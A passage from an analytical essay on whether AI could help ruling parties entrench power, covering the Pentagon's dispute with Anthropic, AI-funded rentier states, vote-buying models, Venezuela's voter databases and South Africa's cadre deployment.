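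The US government's dispute with Anthropic, though about military use rather than party funding, shows how hard a government can press an AI company. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted those limits relaxed, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

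Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. One, passed in 2018, defines this as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise tamper with a product to spy on, disrupt or manipulate its use. To exclude a supplier under this law, the head of the agency must find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency head must also give the supplier notice and a chance to reply, but may delay this if national security is urgently at stake.

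The government argued that it cannot inspect an AI model the way it can inspect hardware, and that Anthropic's restrictions could make military operations fail. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and that the government was punishing the company for its opinions.

Two courts have disagreed about this. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. According to MeriTalk, she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

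On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was already under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

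On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. By September, the Pentagon was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

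An army has good reason to avoid a supplier whose product might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, and a government with no partisan motive could have made the same decision. But a later government could use the same power for partisan ends. If officials can exclude a supplier without showing that it meant any harm, an incumbent may not have to ask AI firms for donations or free services, because the firms' owners can see the risk of not offering them. Myers and colleagues found that corporate committees in the United States already favour incumbents more than they used to, and AI firms have more to gain or lose from the government than most companies do.

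This leverage is weaker against a firm with customers around the world than against a contractor whose only large buyer is Eskom. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet the company was still preparing to sell its shares to the public when the appeals court ruled. Hegseth's order to contractors could have done much more damage than the loss of the Pentagon's own business, but an independent judge stopped it, an obstacle that a ruling party in control of the courts would not face.

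Challengers could also gain support from a company that the government has already punished, since it has less to lose by backing them. But any contracts they promise it depend on their winning.

### If AI paid most of the taxes

The second possibility is more speculative. Rose Hadshar makes the argument in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, written for a nonprofit that gives career advice. It has roughly five premises:

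1. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel.
2. AI replaces much of their work, so income moves from wages to the owners of AI and other capital.
3. AI companies come to provide the vast majority of government revenue.
4. Governments then gain little by spending on citizens, who can no longer exert pressure by going on strike.
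5. Elections may continue, but lobbying, misinformation and the speed of change leave them with little influence.

Hadshar concludes that governments would mostly serve the AI companies. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the result to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on its people. Such states often serve ordinary citizens less well than countries with more varied economies do. If AI did the work, a government would get no return on educating people for jobs.

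Suppose, for illustration, that neglecting schools and clinics would eventually lower people's earnings by 10%. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on earnings would lose 8% of its budget, while one that gets 20% from them would lose only 2%. The second government might save more than that by closing the schools.

The third premise is far from true today. Hadshar notes in the 80,000 Hours profile that no company earns as much as 1% of global GDP. In the United States, taxes on individual incomes and payrolls supply roughly four-fifths of federal revenue, while the corporate income tax, paid by companies in every industry, supplies about a tenth.

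The share of US income that goes to employees has drifted down since the 1970s, which is slight evidence for the second premise. But the decline began decades before modern AI, so it is hard to say how much AI has contributed.

### What oil money did for governments

Oil is the closest historical test, because it can give a government a large income that hardly depends on its citizens' work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic than similar countries without them. Ross suggested that oil income let governments tax lightly, spend generously and pay for stronger security forces. *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World* (Smith, 2004) found that regimes with oil also lasted longer.

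In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) dispute the link between oil and authoritarianism, since oil states may differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were not democracies before they produced oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods and checked whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on oil and minerals. On average they found no such effect, and some estimates pointed towards more democracy.

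Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed these data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, but governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. If this is right, how much oil a country has matters less than who receives the income from it, and the same would probably be true of AI.

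Other studies narrow the effect further. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2015) finds that oil helps dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats, such as officers planning a coup, and not by preventing democracy. That protection would be of limited use to a party whose main danger is losing an election. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2016) finds that windfalls from changes in the price of a country's main commodity export had no effect on political institutions in democracies, but made autocracies more autocratic, especially those that were not yet firmly entrenched. Many authoritarian dominant-party regimes would fit that description. *Lessons from Strange Cases* (Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe, 2008) provides some contrary evidence about democracies, finding that politics was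 less competitive in U.S. states that depended more on natural resources.

Malaysia's experience fits the theory better than the averages do. Oil and gas supplied about 40% of federal revenue in 2009 but only about 15% in 2016. To help fill the gap, the UMNO government introduced a consumption tax in 2015. The opposition promised to abolish it and won the next election. Voters had other reasons to be angry, so this is weak evidence that people watch a government more closely once they are paying for it.

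On balance, the research gives some support to the worry about AI revenue where elections are already unfair, but much less where they are fair. The comparison with oil states could understate the danger, because those states still needed soldiers and clerks, and AI might replace some of them.

### Who would collect the money

For now, AI profits belong to private shareholders, and the leading developers are mostly American. Most ruling parties govern countries that have no leading AI developer. If foreign AI replaced workers in Malaysia or South Africa, the government could lose taxes on wages and gain little beyond what it could raise by taxing data centres or the use of AI. Such a party would resemble the PRI after privatisation more than the Saudi monarchy. The argument that AI could fund a ruling party applies more directly to the United States and China, and to any state that took ownership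 of its AI industry.

Voters could also use the state to claim a share of the gains. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that ordinary regulation might be enough to redistribute them, because the electorate, the press and civil society would fight to keep the power they have. The first premise is also weaker in any country with real elections. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike, but politicians court them because they vote. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work would still need their votes, unless it could ignore or falsify election results.

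For a dominant party, AI revenue would probably matter most in the way Greene describes for state-owned companies in Mexico. The party would still have to win elections, but the revenue could pay for the jobs, pensions and public works that help win them.

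## Trading benefits for votes

Pensions and public works can win votes honestly, but they become a trade when people receive them only if they vote for a particular party. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning and colleagues, 2012) uses two tests to tell the difference: the rules on who receives a benefit must be public, and officials must follow them. An emergency food programme in Argentina failed the second test. It had official criteria, but one researcher found partisan interference with the lists of recipients in 85 of the 127 municipalities she studied.

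To trade a benefit for a vote, a party has to choose a recipient, deliver the benefit, check how that person voted, and punish anyone who took the benefit but voted for someone else. Each step requires information about individual voters, and for most of the twentieth century local party workers kept that information in memory.

### The secret ballot and the broker

The secret ballot makes it hard to trade benefits for votes, because a voter can accept a bag of food and then vote for whomever she likes. Unless the party can judge whether she supports it, it has no reason to give her the food. Stokes (2005), in *Perverse Accountability*, argues that parties solve this problem with brokers, local agents who deliver benefits and judge who supports the party. A broker has usually lived among the same voters for years and expects to keep dealing with them after the election.

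Her evidence comes from Argentina, where the Peronist party had the largest network of brokers. Argentine parties printed their own ballot papers, and a broker could hand a voter one in the taxi to the polling station, which left little chance to swap it. (Argentina's national elections changed to a single official ballot in 2025.) But brokers relied mostly on knowing people. When Stokes and colleagues surveyed several hundred of them, more than 80% thought they would realise if a neighbour they often dealt with had voted for another candidate. Almost all said they could tell from daily contact, because the neighbour stops asking for favours or can't look them in the eye.

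Nobody could compare these claims with actual ballots, and brokers have reason to exaggerate. But the trade can work as long as voters believe the claims. In a 2003 survey, 37% of Argentine voters thought that party workers could find out how a person had voted.

### When a voter keeps the bargain

Stokes turns this into a model of repeated elections. The ruling party stands at x₁ on a line of policy views and its challenger at x₂, with x* halfway between them. A voter at xᵢ who is closer to the challenger dislikes voting for the ruling party, and the cost to her works out as (x₂ − x₁)(xᵢ − x*). The benefit is worth b to her. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about the next election compared with this one, and p is the chance that the party finds out if she breaks the bargain. If it does find out, it never pays her again. (A Peronist organiser said of such a voter: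 "He's dead. He died, forever.")

She keeps the bargain if

x* ≤ xᵢ ≤ x* + λb/(x₂ − x₁), where λ = pβ/(1 − β + pβ)

λ is the fraction of the benefit's value that acts as an incentive to obey. If p is zero, λ is also zero, and the party can buy the votes only of people who don't care which party wins.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruling party is at 0, the challenger is at 1, b is 0.4 and β is 0.8. Voting for the ruling party costs a voter at 0.7 exactly 0.2, half the value of the benefit. She keeps the bargain if λ is at least one half, which means a detection chance of at least 25%. If voters are spread evenly along the line, the party can buy the following share of them:

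| Chance of detecting a broken bargain (p) | λ | Share of all voters the party can buy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 32% |

The first improvements in checking how people vote help a party the most. A party with no brokers would gain a great deal from even a mediocre method, but a perfect one would add little if the party's brokers already caught half of the people who take benefits and don't vote for it.

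The model also implies that benefits work best on poor voters, who value a small gift more, and in places where votes are easier to observe. Both predictions fit Stokes's 2001–2002 survey of 1,920 Argentines. She estimates a 13% chance that a very poor Peronist supporter had received something from a party and admitted that it influenced her vote, compared with 0.2% for a very rich one. The figure falls to 7% for a poor voter who picked up her ballot paper in the booth instead of getting it from a party worker. People in smaller towns were also more likely to have received something.

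### Brokers who cheat their own party

The model has been much less accurate about who receives benefits. It predicts that parties will give them to people who are indifferent or mildly opposed, because loyal supporters will vote for the party anyway. But when Stokes and colleagues asked brokers how another broker would divide ten places on social programmes, more than 70% said that he would favour loyal voters over indifferent ones, even though both were certain to vote. In Mexico's 2000 election, half of those who reported a gift from a party supported the PRI, and 28% supported no party. In the Indian state of Karnataka, members of the village council president's party were 13 percentage points more likely than others to have received a job or benefit from the council.

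Two analyses of the 2001–2002 Argentine survey disagree about how people who had received benefits viewed the Peronists. In 2005 Stokes reported that 10% of them rated the party "very good", compared with 31% of other people. The later book reports almost the same figures, 11% and 32%, for those who rated the party "very bad". These results can't both be right, and one of the analyses probably reversed the rating scale. The later book's result agrees with two other Argentine surveys and with the results from the other countries.

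Surveys that ask people whether they took gifts for their votes miss many cases, because people don't like to admit it. In Nicaragua, 2.5% admitted it when asked directly, but a method that hid each person's answer gave an estimate of 24%.

Stokes and colleagues attribute the preference for loyal voters to brokers' own interests. Party leaders can't easily see which votes a broker has changed, so they judge him by the size of his following, such as how many people he brings to a rally, and loyal supporters are the cheapest to bring. Some brokers also steal benefits meant for voters. Over 90% of survey respondents who answered a question about this said that at least some brokers do it, and about a quarter of the whole sample said that half of them do.

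Brokers can also change sides. In Petare, a huge, poor district of Caracas that had been a stronghold of President Hugo Chávez, the opposition won the mayor's office in 2008 partly by recruiting brokers who had worked for other parties, including Chávez's. By 2010 the opposition had divided Petare into 38 zones, each with a chief, six assistants and a quota of voters to bring to the polls. A ruling party that depends on brokers loses some of its money to theft, spends much of the rest on people who would have voted for it anyway, and may lose brokers it has trained to the opposition.

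### Punishing towns instead of people

Because election results by town are public, a party can reward and punish whole towns instead of relying on individual brokers. The PRI did this through its control of municipal budgets.

PRONASOL, an anti-poverty programme that President Carlos Salinas began after his disputed victory in 1988, is the best-studied example. It cost about 1.2% of GDP a year between 1989 and 1994. Díaz-Cayeros, Estévez and Magaloni compared its spending with election results and found that municipalities dominated by the PRI received significantly more per person than those that voted for other parties. The party favoured loans and other benefits that it could withdraw from individuals in places where it was strong, but built more public works, which opposition voters could use too, where elections were closer. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2004* estimated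 that PRONASOL reduced poverty by only about 3%, and that spreading the same money over the whole population would have reduced it by 13%.

Malaysia's federal government treated Terengganu, an oil-producing state, in a similar way. After an opposition party won the state in 1999, the federal government stopped paying oil royalties to the state government and spent the money there through its own agencies. UMNO's coalition won the state back in 2004.

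This method is crude, because a town that votes for the opposition also contains ruling-party voters. Singapore's government gave priority in housing repairs to constituencies that had elected it, and in 1985 an opposition member asked about government supporters who lived in other constituencies. The minister replied, "It is regrettable, but it can't be helped."

### Payments that don't depend on the vote

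Dominant parties also give some benefits without requiring votes in return. In 2012 Malaysia's government began paying RM500 (about US$160) to households that earned less than RM3,000 a month, and by 2018 around seven million people were receiving larger payments. Eligibility depended on income, and recipients could vote as they liked, though Mahathir Mohamad, by then an opponent of the government, called the payments bribery. The ruling party, UMNO, lost the 2018 election, and the next government kept the payments under a new name.

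Malaysia's preferences for Malays and other indigenous groups in university places, house prices and share ownership are harder to classify. They favour a group that mostly voted for UMNO or other Malay parties, and officials can check a person's ethnicity far more easily than her vote. But a Malay who voted for the opposition still qualified, so the government could not use the preferences to punish her individually. The preferences were politically valuable because people feared that another government would abolish them. With public contracts, however, officials could choose among Malay businessmen and reward those close to the party.

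South Africans have a similar debate about social grants, which go to well over a third of the population. Those who regard the grants as patronage point to ANC politicians who told voters that the grants came from the party or would end if it lost. In 2014 one provincial minister said that people who took grants and voted for the opposition were stealing. But the law sets the conditions, a national agency pays the money, and recipients don't lose their grants by voting for another party. Between 2014 and 2024 the number of recipients rose while the ANC's share of the vote fell from 62% to 40%. The grants probably helped the party as any popular policy would, and voters' mistaken fear of losing them probably helped it a little more. Food parcels and local jobs, which officials can hand out as they like, are closer to ordinary patronage.

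### Venezuela's lists

Venezuela shows what a government can do with a database and no AI. In 2002 and 2003, opponents of Chávez organised three petitions for a vote on removing him. More than 4.7 million people signed at least one. A pro-government legislator published the signers' names online, and a billboard in Caracas carried the warning "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." In 2004 the government's supporters put the third petition into a program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. A local activist could type in a voter's identity number and see her address, whether she had signed, and whether she took part in certain social programmes. The software also marked people who tended not to vote.

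After Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004, copies of the list of petition signers spread through government offices. In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2009), Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues matched the list to national household surveys by birth date, sex and district. The gap in earnings and employment between signers and non-signers had been stable until 2004. In 2005–2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5% relative to those of non-signers, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points (1.3 in the version they published in 2011).

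Signers of the third petition lost about 9% of their earnings, while those who had signed only the first or second had no detectable loss. Both groups had publicly opposed Chávez, but the Maisanta program listed only signers of the third petition. This is good evidence that the program caused much of the loss, though officials also had the most reason to resent the third petition because it forced the vote.

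Chávez's supporters also gained. His side had organised its own petitions, against opposition legislators. Stokes and colleagues found that about 25% of the signers were in one of two government education programmes that paid their students, compared with 11% of other voters. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers could match only about a quarter of their survey respondents to the list.

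Because people had to sign their names, the petitions gave the government information that a secret ballot would have hidden. In 2017 Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, introduced a broader system, the homeland card, which many Venezuelans needed for subsidised food and cash bonuses. A 2018 Reuters investigation found that the card's database, which the Chinese company ZTE helped build, held information on income, medical history, benefits, party membership and whether a person had voted. At the 2018 presidential election, government supporters set up stands near polling stations to scan people's cards, and Maduro promised a reward to those who had them scanned.

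Scanning a voter's Fatherland Card in Venezuela showed that she had turned up, but not whom she had voted for. The card had been in use for seven years when Maduro lost the 2024 election, according to the opposition's tally sheets. Hunger and dependence on the state may have kept some voters loyal, but the card was not enough to win an election for a government this unpopular.

### What AI changes at each step

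AI would help a ruling party most in choosing whom to pay. A government that links its tax, welfare, health and employment records can find people who are poor enough for a small benefit to matter. AI could also estimate each person's politics, so that the party could direct benefits to undecided voters, whom brokers tend to neglect. The accuracy of these estimates would depend on clues such as petitions, donations, party membership or social-media posts. Eitan Hersh found in *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) that American campaigns relied heavily on public records of party registration and race, and that their guesses about voters were much less accurate where states did not collect them. Better models can infer more from weak clues, but nobody has shown that a ruling party has chosen welfare recipients this way.

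Parties have tried to combine welfare and voter data. Before the 2019 election in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, police investigated whether a campaign app used by the ruling Telugu Desam Party contained government data on millions of citizens. The party, which denied wrongdoing, lost the election heavily.

A government needs little AI to pay benefits straight into bank accounts, which gives brokers no chance to steal the money. AI can add personal contact. It can write to each recipient in her own dialect, remind her which party raised the payment, answer her questions about it and help with the next application. This might replace a broker's paperwork, and it would avoid defections like those in Petare, where brokers went over to the opposition. But it would be a poor substitute for a broker who lives nearby and can find a recipient's son a job, or notice that she no longer looks him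 in the eye.

For the same reason, AI helps much less with checking the vote. A model can estimate a woman's politics from her age, address and job, but these stay the same however she votes. If the party treats her the same either way, she has no reason to obey it. Stokes's model can be extended to include q, the chance that the party wrongly punishes someone who kept the bargain. Then λ becomes β(p − q)/(1 − β + pβ). In the earlier example, with p at 0.5, the party could buy 27% of voters if it never wrongly punished anyone. If q is 0.3, it can buy only 11%. If p and q are equal, as they are when the party relies on a prediction from fixed facts, it can buy nobody.

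To do better, the party needs evidence of the votes themselves, such as a photograph that each voter has to take of her ballot paper, or separate results for very small polling stations. AI could sort millions of such photographs. Turnout is easier to monitor because officials record who voted, so a party could use AI to find supporters who stay at home and pay them to vote. It could also exploit the belief that it can find out how people voted. In the 2003 survey, some Argentines who thought parties could do this guessed that computers were involved. A government that boasts about its AI might frighten voters even if it can't see their ballots, at least until enough of them notice that neighbours who voted for the opposition kept their pensions.

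Automated decisions make punishment easier to carry out and to deny. A broker who cuts off a family has to face them, and they know whom to blame. A computer system can stop a payment with no explanation beyond "ineligible". Automated systems already cut people off by mistake. The Indian state of Telangana links government databases to judge who qualifies for subsidised food, and Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the state had cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards over several years, often without visiting the household. When India's Supreme Court ordered new checks, officials found that thousands of the families cut off were eligible. In Serbia, Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) describes poor families, many of them Roma, who lost assistance after a new registry combined their records and flagged them. Serbia has had the same ruling party since 2012, but Amnesty's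 evidence concerns errors and discrimination against the poor, not punishment of opposition voters. It does show that a government can wrongly stop many people's benefits and leave them struggling to find out why.

Challengers that govern a city or a state can trade benefits of their own, as the opposition in Petare did with street-sweeping jobs. AI may help other challengers by making brokers less necessary. About a third of the Argentines whom Stokes and colleagues surveyed said they would turn to a party worker in a serious family crisis. Such people need, in part, to know which office to go to and how to fill in the form. An AI assistant can tell them, and it doesn't have to come from the ruling party.

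### Rules that take the choice away

Mexico also provides the best evidence that a government can use data to stop benefits being traded for votes. In 1997, under a PRI president, it started Progresa, which paid cash to mothers in poor families who kept their children in school and took them to medical check-ups. The lower house of Congress approved the formula for distributing the money as part of the budget. Officials later paid the money into bank accounts, and random-sample surveys checked whether recipients met the criteria. Stokes and colleagues report a close match. Pérez Yarahuán, who studied federal programmes between 1999 and 2005, found that politics had limited influence on how much money each municipality received, and that this may have depended on the programme's rules.

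Researchers disagree about whether Progresa won votes anyway. Ana De La O found that villages that joined early had higher turnout and gave more votes to the incumbent party in 2000. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera reanalysed the data in 2020 and found no such effect. Either way, a mother kept her payment even if she voted for the opposition, which is the difference that matters for entrenchment.

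An electronic card does not guarantee this. In 2011 the PRI's candidate for governor of the State of Mexico, Eruviel Ávila, gave out more than two million cards that looked much like Progresa's. The cards, called La Efectiva, promised holders two benefits from a long list if he won, which he did. In 2019 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador abolished Progresa's successor. His government replaced it with universal pensions and other direct payments, which it said would cut out corrupt middlemen. But it used thousands of field workers to build the new register of recipients, and many of them had campaigned for his party, Morena. The pensions depend on age and not on a vote, so they are much closer to South Africa's grants than to PRONASOL. The field workers are the weak point because, like the old brokers, they know who receives what and can claim the credit for their party.

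AI could strengthen either kind of system. A government could use it to apply a published formula to every applicant, explain each refusal and find officials who add their friends to the list. That would remove more discretion than Progresa did, and would cost less than sending inspectors. The same government could instead keep the formula secret and adjust it before an election. It wouldn't need to record anyone's party, since a model that rates certain districts as high-risk for fraud could cut off opposition voters while appearing neutral.

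The outcome therefore depends mostly on whether people outside the party can check the decisions. If the government publishes its criteria and its refusals by district, a newspaper or a challenger can use its own AI to check whether places that vote against the government lose more benefits than equally poor places that don't. A legal barrier between welfare records and party databases would make abuse harder, and an appeal to an independent court can restore a payment, as it did for some families in Telangana. Maisanta's victims had neither protection, and the officials who looked up their names worked for the government the victims had tried to remove.

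## Officials and party politicians whose cooperation the incumbent needs

A ruling party depends on officials to carry out its orders, and they can refuse, work slowly or leak documents to the press. An official in Caracas who found a job applicant's name on the Maisanta list, for example, could still have hired her. Senior politicians can also leave the party and run against it. Dominant parties worked hard to keep both groups loyal, and some of the worst damage they suffered came from people whose loyalty they lost. If AI can do officials' work, a ruling party may need far fewer officials.

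### Loyal officials in Mexico and South Africa

Mexico's federal government had no general career civil service until 2003, after the PRI had lost the presidency. Under the PRI, most ordinary employees had secure jobs and belonged to unions that were part of the party. Senior officials were "employees of trust", whom a minister could dismiss at any time. Most owed their posts to a more powerful politician and moved with him from one ministry to the next, and thousands of posts changed hands whenever a new president took office. An official who blocked an improper payment risked his career. Greene considers this kind of control essential.

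When the ANC came to power in 1994, most senior officials had served the apartheid government, and the negotiated settlement protected their jobs for several years. The party responded with "cadre deployment", which meant placing trusted people in positions of influence. It had developed the idea in exile in Zambia in 1985, and in 1997 a national conference decided to set up deployment committees throughout the party. Politicsweb's *Cadre deployment* reproduces a later High Court judgment that quotes the policy. The policy credits deployment with helping to end white control of the public service and limiting "bureaucratic sabotage by reactionary forces". Its immediate goal was to give the party a firmer grip on "the levers of the state".

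The policy gives priority to the cabinet, the civil service from director level up, local government, educational institutions, ambassadors and independent statutory commissions. Some of these posts are political in most countries, but independent commissions should be neutral between parties. Filling them with loyalists amounts to institutional capture, even if the loyalists are all competent.

The national committee's minutes from 2018 to 2021 show how it worked. According to the journalist Molefe Seeletsa, candidates applied to the committee instead of to the departments that had vacancies. In May 2018 the committee allowed the environment minister to choose from her own shortlist. In December it approved the names for a nuclear energy board because the chair was a long-standing ANC member and all the others were also from the party. In January 2019 it reminded the trade minister to go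 through the deployment process before advertising any post. It also recommended candidates for judgeships, which President Cyril Ramaphosa later said was outside its role.

The ANC replies that the committee only recommends candidates, who need not belong to the party, and that the minister decides. It says the best-qualified person should get the job. According to the Mail & Guardian, Ramaphosa told the court that parties influence appointments in many democracies, citing a 2007 study by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He accepted that people had abused the policy but denied that this made it unconstitutional. He also pointed out that one judge the committee recommended in 2019 did not get a seat on the Constitutional Court. But ministers owed their positions to the ANC, which gave them a strong reason to follow the committee's recommendations.

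### What the Zondo Commission and the courts decided

In 2018 a commission led by the judge Raymond Zondo began to investigate "state capture", in which the Gupta family, businessmen close to President Jacob Zuma, gained influence over state companies and appointments. Daily Maverick's *The ANC government* (2024) reports that the commission identified cadre deployment as one of the main causes. According to Haffajee's *Cadre deployment unconstitutional and illegal* (2022), Zondo saw no reason for the ANC's deployment committee to exist. He argued that the Public Service Act sets out how officials must choose appointees. IRR's *President’s response to cadre deployment fails badly*, a critical article from a South African think tank, quotes a passage concluding that an official who carries out the committee's recommendation when filling a public service post breaks the law. In July 2022 the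 ANC said it would review the policy, according to Polity's *ANC to 'review' cadre deployment policies after studying Zondo's findings* (2022).

The Democratic Alliance (DA), the largest opposition party, asked the High Court in Pretoria to strike down the ANC's cadre deployment policy, and lost in February 2024. The judges read Zondo's words more narrowly than the newspapers had, as a finding about what officials may do rather than about the policy. They ruled that the DA had not identified which clauses violated which rights, and that it should have relied on ordinary employment laws instead of the constitution. They also found no admissible evidence that the committee had taken decisions away from ministers, because the minutes don't show what happened after each meeting. In their view, a party may influence senior appointments as long as it respects the "bright line" between party and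 state. Connect Radio's *Cadre deployment can't be faulted in principle and will continue* (2024) reports that the ANC announced the same day that deployment would continue.

The judgment still allows challenges to individual appointments. In an earlier case, a court had cancelled an appointment in the Amathole district because the municipality had simply obeyed the ANC's regional committee. To win such a case, an opponent must prove interference, usually with documents the party holds. The DA spent years trying to get the ANC's. Nine days before the High Court ruling, the Constitutional Court refused to hear the ANC's appeal against an order to hand over more than a decade of committee records, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Concourt denies ANC leave to appeal cadre deployment order* (2024). Shiko's *Blow suffers ANC as court dismisses cadre deployment appeal* reports that a court later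 found the party in contempt for failing to comply fully, and then refused it permission to appeal.

When the DA itself sought to appeal, the North Gauteng High Court saw no prospect that another court would decide the case differently (*Democratic Alliance v African National Congress and Others*, 2025). The DA then petitioned the Supreme Court of Appeal, according to *DA files papers with SCA over ANC cadre deployment policy* (Qodashe, 2025).

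Even party members sometimes refused to cooperate. Themba Maseko, an ANC member who ran the government's communication service, testified that in 2010 he refused to direct state advertising to a Gupta newspaper. He lost the post a few months later. Deputy finance minister Mcebisi Jonas testified that in 2015 he turned down the finance ministry and a bribe of R600 million. The Guptas deny wrongdoing. The two accounts, both from people the ANC had put in office, helped start the investigation.

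### Why senior politicians stay

Politicians with their own following can do a ruling party more harm than most officials can. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni 2008) begins with a model of the difficulty a dictator has in dealing with them. A potential rival first decides whether to build his own organisation, at a cost. The ruler then decides whether to offer him a reward, and the rival decides whether to rebel.

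If the rival has built nothing, he is no threat, and the ruler has no reason to reward him. If he has built an organisation, he controls a fraction f of the value of national office, O. A rebellion would cost him r and succeed with probability v. Once the ruler has offered the reward, the rival compares

fO − c + t if he accepts, with vO − c + t − r if he rebels.

The reward t is in both expressions, so it doesn't affect the rival's choice. He rebels whenever (v − f)O is greater than r. The ruler therefore has no reason to pay the reward, since it wouldn't stop a strong rival from rebelling and a weak one wouldn't rebel anyway.

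In Magaloni's theory, a party gets round this by offering a career instead of a single payment. Suppose a loyal politician has a chance n of holding office in each future period. The first office is worth o, each later one is worth 1 + π times the one before, and he values the next period at δ times the present one. As long as δ(1 + π) is below 1, loyalty is worth

V = nδo / (1 − δ(1 + π))

Officials and party politicians will believe in a party career only if they expect the party to last and the party, not the leader alone, decides who gets the posts.

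Where other parties can run, an unhappy politician can also leave the ruling party peacefully. In the same notation, he leaves if pO − k is greater than V, the value of staying loyal, where p is his chance of winning national office from outside and k is the cost of leaving. With the invented values O = 100, k = 10, o = 2, n = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and π = 0.05, loyalty is worth about 16, so he leaves only if his chance of winning is above 26%.

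Magaloni uses this threat to explain why dominant parties want huge victories even when a narrow one would keep them in office. Ambitious politicians infer from a landslide with high turnout that p is close to zero. The threat also explains why such parties need popular support, or at least the appearance of it, to keep their own leaders united. In her data on dictatorships between 1950 and 2000, party regimes that allowed opposition parties did not last as long as those that banned them, which suggests that the peaceful way out makes a regime less durable.

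### The politicians who left

Three prominent politicians left Mexico's ruling party to run for president between 1940 and 1952. All of them lost, and nobody of similar standing tried again for 35 years. Then Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former governor whose father had been one of Mexico's most popular presidents, began a campaign inside the PRI for a more open choice of its presidential candidate, whom the sitting president by custom chose alone. Cárdenas also opposed the government's austerity after the debt crisis. He left the party in 1987 after President Miguel de la Madrid chose Carlos Salinas, the minister most closely associated with austerity, as the candidate.

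A small party that had usually supported the PRI nominated Cárdenas, so he did not have to register a new one. Other former allies of the PRI joined it in supporting him. The system for reporting early results broke down on election night in July 1988, and the official count later gave him 31% and Salinas about 50%. Many Mexicans believe Cárdenas really won.

In Malaysia, Mahathir Mohamad led the ruling party, UMNO, through one split and later led a second split against it. In 1987 he kept the party presidency by 43 votes against Tengku Razaleigh Hamzah, who founded his own party, lost two elections and returned to UMNO in 1996. Mahathir retired as prime minister in 2003. In July 2015 a later prime minister, Najib Razak, dismissed his deputy, Muhyiddin Yassin, who had criticised his handling of the 1MDB scandal, and Najib's government removed the attorney general, who was helping to investigate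 it. The next year Mahathir and Muhyiddin founded a new party, Bersatu, which competed for the rural Malay voters whom other opposition parties had struggled to reach, and its coalition won the 2018 election.

South Africa's ANC expelled Julius Malema, the head of its youth league, in 2012. In 2013 he founded the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), which wanted to nationalise mines and take land without compensation. The ANC suffered a larger loss in December 2023, when Zuma, whom it had forced to resign as president, backed a new party, uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), named after the ANC's old armed wing. MK did best in Zuma's home province, KwaZulu-Natal, and helped to end the ANC's majority in 2024.

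| Who left, and when the new challenge began | Ruling party's previous national result | Challenger's first national result |
|---|---|---|
| Cárdenas, Mexico, 1987 | 71% of votes (1982) | 31% of votes |
| Razaleigh, Malaysia, late 1980s | 148 of 177 seats (1986) | 8 of 180 seats |
| Former defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota, South Africa, 2008 | 70% of votes (2004) | 7% of votes |
| Malema, South Africa, 2013 | 66% of votes (2009) | 6% of votes |
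| Mahathir, Malaysia, 2016 | 47% of votes, 133 of 222 seats (2013) | 13 of 222 seats |
| Zuma, South Africa, 2023 | 58% of votes (2019) | 15% of votes |

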